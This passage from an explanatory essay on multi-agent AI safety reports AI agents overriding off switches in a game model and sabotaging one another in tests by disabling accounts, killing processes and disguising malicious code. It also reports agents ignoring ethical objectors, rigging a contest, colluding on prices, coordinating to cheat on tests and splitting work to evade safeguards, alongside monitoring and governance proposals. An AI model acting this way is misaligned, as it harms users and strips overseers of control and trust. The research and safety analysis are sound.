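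This happens because Agent 2 changes the decision that Agent 1 can ask about. Once Agent 2 has launched its campaign, Agent 1 only decides whether to move 40% of the budget to its own campaign. The move is worth 0.4(u₁ − u₂), and Agent 1 expects to gain 0.384 from it. Its uncertainty is also smaller because less is at stake, so the threshold falls to 0.16. If Agent 1 waited, the decision might be to run only Agent 2's campaign, which Agent 1 thinks is a bad one.

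The same rule implies that acting without permission remains a stable outcome for any value between 0.3 and 0.5, if each agent thinks equally badly of the other's campaign. The result therefore doesn't depend on using an agent at 0.48, which is only just willing to wait.

Corrigibility does compose if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, because the other agent's contribution is then the same whatever an agent does and doesn't affect its choice. A small departure from this is enough to break the result. If the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action expects 0.55 when the other agent also acts, so it stops asking.

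The failure depends on the person making mistakes, because an agent could never lose by waiting if the person always picked the best option. Better overseers would therefore help. So would an off switch that agents cannot bypass, since "acting" in the example means overriding the switch. The agents also choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication could help agents agree to wait, though in this example Agent 1 would have an incentive to break the agreement.

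An earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper has a simpler example, in which two countries' cyber-defence systems detect the same threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. A system that waits while the other acts gets only 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable, because neither system would gain by doing something different from what it expects the other to do. A test of one system could not show which outcome would occur.

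*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way for an agent to pass corrigibility on to the agents it creates, partly by penalising it for creating any that are not corrigible. That could suit an orchestrator and its subagents. It would not help with the two countries' systems, because neither created the other.

### Consultants who stopped emailing the objectors

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested conduct instead of corrigibility. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations in which copies of the same model had different roles. In ten tasks, a consultancy wrote a business proposal based on a case in which US regulators had accused a real company of breaking the law. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide had gained through discriminatory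 lending. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. False news drew more views, and treating patients cost money, so the most profitable answer was never the most ethical.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Another model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 against Claude's constitution, the document that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more tasks and a refusal counts as perfectly ethical, but without the refusals it was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also gave single agents higher ethics scores, averaging 0.72 against 0.38 for organisations on a scale from 0 to 1.

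The transcripts suggest two causes. First, dividing the work meant that some agents saw only part of it. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents that only searched the web or made financial projections did not. Second, the concerns had little effect. Other agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then left those colleagues off later emails. Agents in a group can rely on a colleague for the ethical check, which a single agent cannot do. On the news task, one agent had written a fairly balanced algorithm itself, yet approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

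But when Shen and colleagues switched to Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on two of the three kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.483 to 0.045 for the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 for sepsis. It stayed at 0.142 for the news recommender because single agents and organisations became more ethical by the same amount. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

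A group of individually aligned systems can therefore be misaligned, but it isn't clear how often this happens. The results with Opus 4.5 are encouraging because better training of the individual model was apparently enough on most tasks, without any redesign of the organisations. Still, Shen and colleagues had to test organisations to find out which tasks those were.

### Three agents and one program

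The agents in those organisations shared a goal, but Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting goals. It asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Each run lasted four hours, with 120 runs per model.

Each agent in Anthropic's tests had an ordinary programming task that would have been harmless if the agent had been working alone. But every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

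How the conflicts ended depended on the model. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents cleaned up their malicious code, and many apologised and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic doesn't attribute the truces to greater ability alone, because its strongest models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards.

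Agents that reached a truce did not always return the decision to people. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others gave up what their users had asked for.

A tester could measure how much of this behaviour requires other agents by replacing two of the three with a simple script that keeps restoring the old program. If the remaining agent attacked the script just as aggressively, an ordinary test of one model would be enough to predict the sabotage.

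### Shared failures and growing ambitions

Anderson fears failures that affect many copies at once. People who worry about misaligned AI usually imagine a system that secretly pursues the same goal in every situation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had a goal that depended on their situation, a strong desire to score well on a test. Anderson argues that such a goal can also be very dangerous if thousands of copies face the same situation.

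He describes two ways it could happen. Agents could pass a harmful idea to each other, or many could separately encounter the same trigger, for instance in a codebase that every agent at a company uses. The second way requires no communication, and it undermines any safety argument that relies on models having no consistent goal across situations. He recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family.

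There is good evidence that copies of a system behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of three agents that sorted cases by urgency, in which errors coincided 3.53 times as often as independent errors would have. These mistakes and coincidences make it plausible that copies would also become misaligned together, but they don't show that this happens.

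Anderson concedes that the Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have brought together agents that were already misaligned more than it made agents misaligned. He also cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which it was easy to prevent harmful ideas from spreading between agents, at least for now.

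He claims, more speculatively, that uncontrolled groups tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they come from. He gives three reasons. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, so it has more reason to start a group. Within a group, an agent that picks up an ambitious goal has more reason to win over the others. And if people or accidents keep shutting groups down, those with the most persistent goals survive.

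The incident partly supports the first reason, since agents mostly looked for each other after getting stuck. But they were stuck on test problems, which are not very ambitious, and the group kept to its aim of passing the test. Anderson expects this to change as models improve, because the agents that still get stuck will be those attempting the most ambitious tasks. His third reason is weaker because a group can be very persistent about something trivial, as OpenAI's agents were when they rebuilt their message boards.

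### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, want to regulate the interactions between agents as well as the agents themselves. They suggest four layers of protection:

- *Market design* sets the rules under which agents trade and communicate. Agents work in an environment with controlled access to the outside world, and each has an identity tied to a legal owner.
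- *Baseline safety* sets conditions for entry. An agent has to be aligned, resist manipulation, and stop when an authorised person tells it to.
- *Monitoring* looks for dangerous patterns across the whole market, such as a sudden jump in what a group can do.
- *Regulation* adds legal liability, insurance and international standards.

Many of the rules come from finance. An agent might have to deposit money before taking on a risky task, and lose it if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously. "Circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if the number of transactions rose suddenly. If a group acquired too much computing power or created new agents too quickly, the system could isolate it and limit its resources. Stopping one agent would not be enough, so the market would also have to track every task the agent had passed on.

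Tomašev and colleagues think a group might even be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see messages and payments more easily than the internal workings of one system. Anthropic's pricing experiment is a reason for caution, because transparency also helps agents that want to coordinate. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. A regulator could have seen all of those prices and still found no agreement to punish.

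The layers work best if they fail for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues state. Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets through. But if one attack in 50 exploits a weakness that all four layers share, at least that many get through. AI systems would probably do much of the monitoring, and some could be copies of the models they monitor.

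The proposal has other drawbacks, most of which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Agents are useful because they affect the outside world, but every connection to it is also a way out. People who approve important actions could face more requests than they can read. Careful agents may lose business to cheaper, careless ones, and whoever controls the market's central infrastructure could misuse it. Many of the measures do not exist yet, and the rules would cover only agents inside the market. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report on the Australian government's industry website, separately discusses agents under "singular governance", on which a company can impose rules today. It is much less clear who could impose rules on agents with many owners.

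### Testing larger and larger groups

Crawley and Tanaka model a population of agents as having a critical size, and they propose "population pacing" to stay below it. A developer would gradually increase the number of agents in a controlled environment, use the results to estimate the critical size, and keep deployments smaller than that. They call the tests "ecological red teaming", after the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

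The effect of a small increase in group size would be hard to measure. In the main example, the success rate rises from 10% with 16 agents to 12.2% with 32. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester would need about 3,300 trials at each size for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing 16 agents with 512 would take only about 190 trials at each size, and fewer agents in total. But 512 is above the critical size in the example, so this more informative test could get out of control. A developer would need to be confident in the containment before learning how dangerous the group is.

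Measuring success at a fixed size also doesn't show how a group's aims develop. Anderson notes that tests of single agents can't show this, and neither can a short test of a large group. A better test would let groups run for days, as OpenAI's agents did, and vary whether their members share a task, have conflicting tasks, or encounter the same trigger.

### How strong the members have to be

Most of the current approach is arguably worth keeping. Every serious incident so far involved strong models, which only a few companies make. If groups are dangerous only when their members are strong, safeguards on those models cover most of the risk. Improving the individual model also helped in both experiments on conduct. The ethical gap nearly closed on most tasks with Opus 4.5, and Mythos 5 almost always made peace. A regulator with limited time might do more good by improving the tests of ten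 frontier models than by trying to test thousands of possible groups.

This is a good argument for where to begin, but the incidents show its limits. GTG-1002 got around a strong model's safeguards by dividing up the work. Companies that make strong models would therefore have to monitor what a customer's agents do together, even if no weak model ever becomes a threat.

The problem is more serious if weak systems can form a capable group. Hammond and colleagues describe how evaluations of individual models are used to decide which systems need more scrutiny. A rule that applies only to models above a certain size or ability would miss a group of smaller or weaker ones, however capable the group became. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because the rule would then cover thousands of harmless models and still not account for how people combine them.

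A rule could instead depend on how much computing power a group uses or how quickly it adds agents, as Tomašev and colleagues propose for their markets. A cloud company could check this for agents that run on its own machines. Checking would be much harder if the agents were spread over many companies or ran on computers they had broken into.
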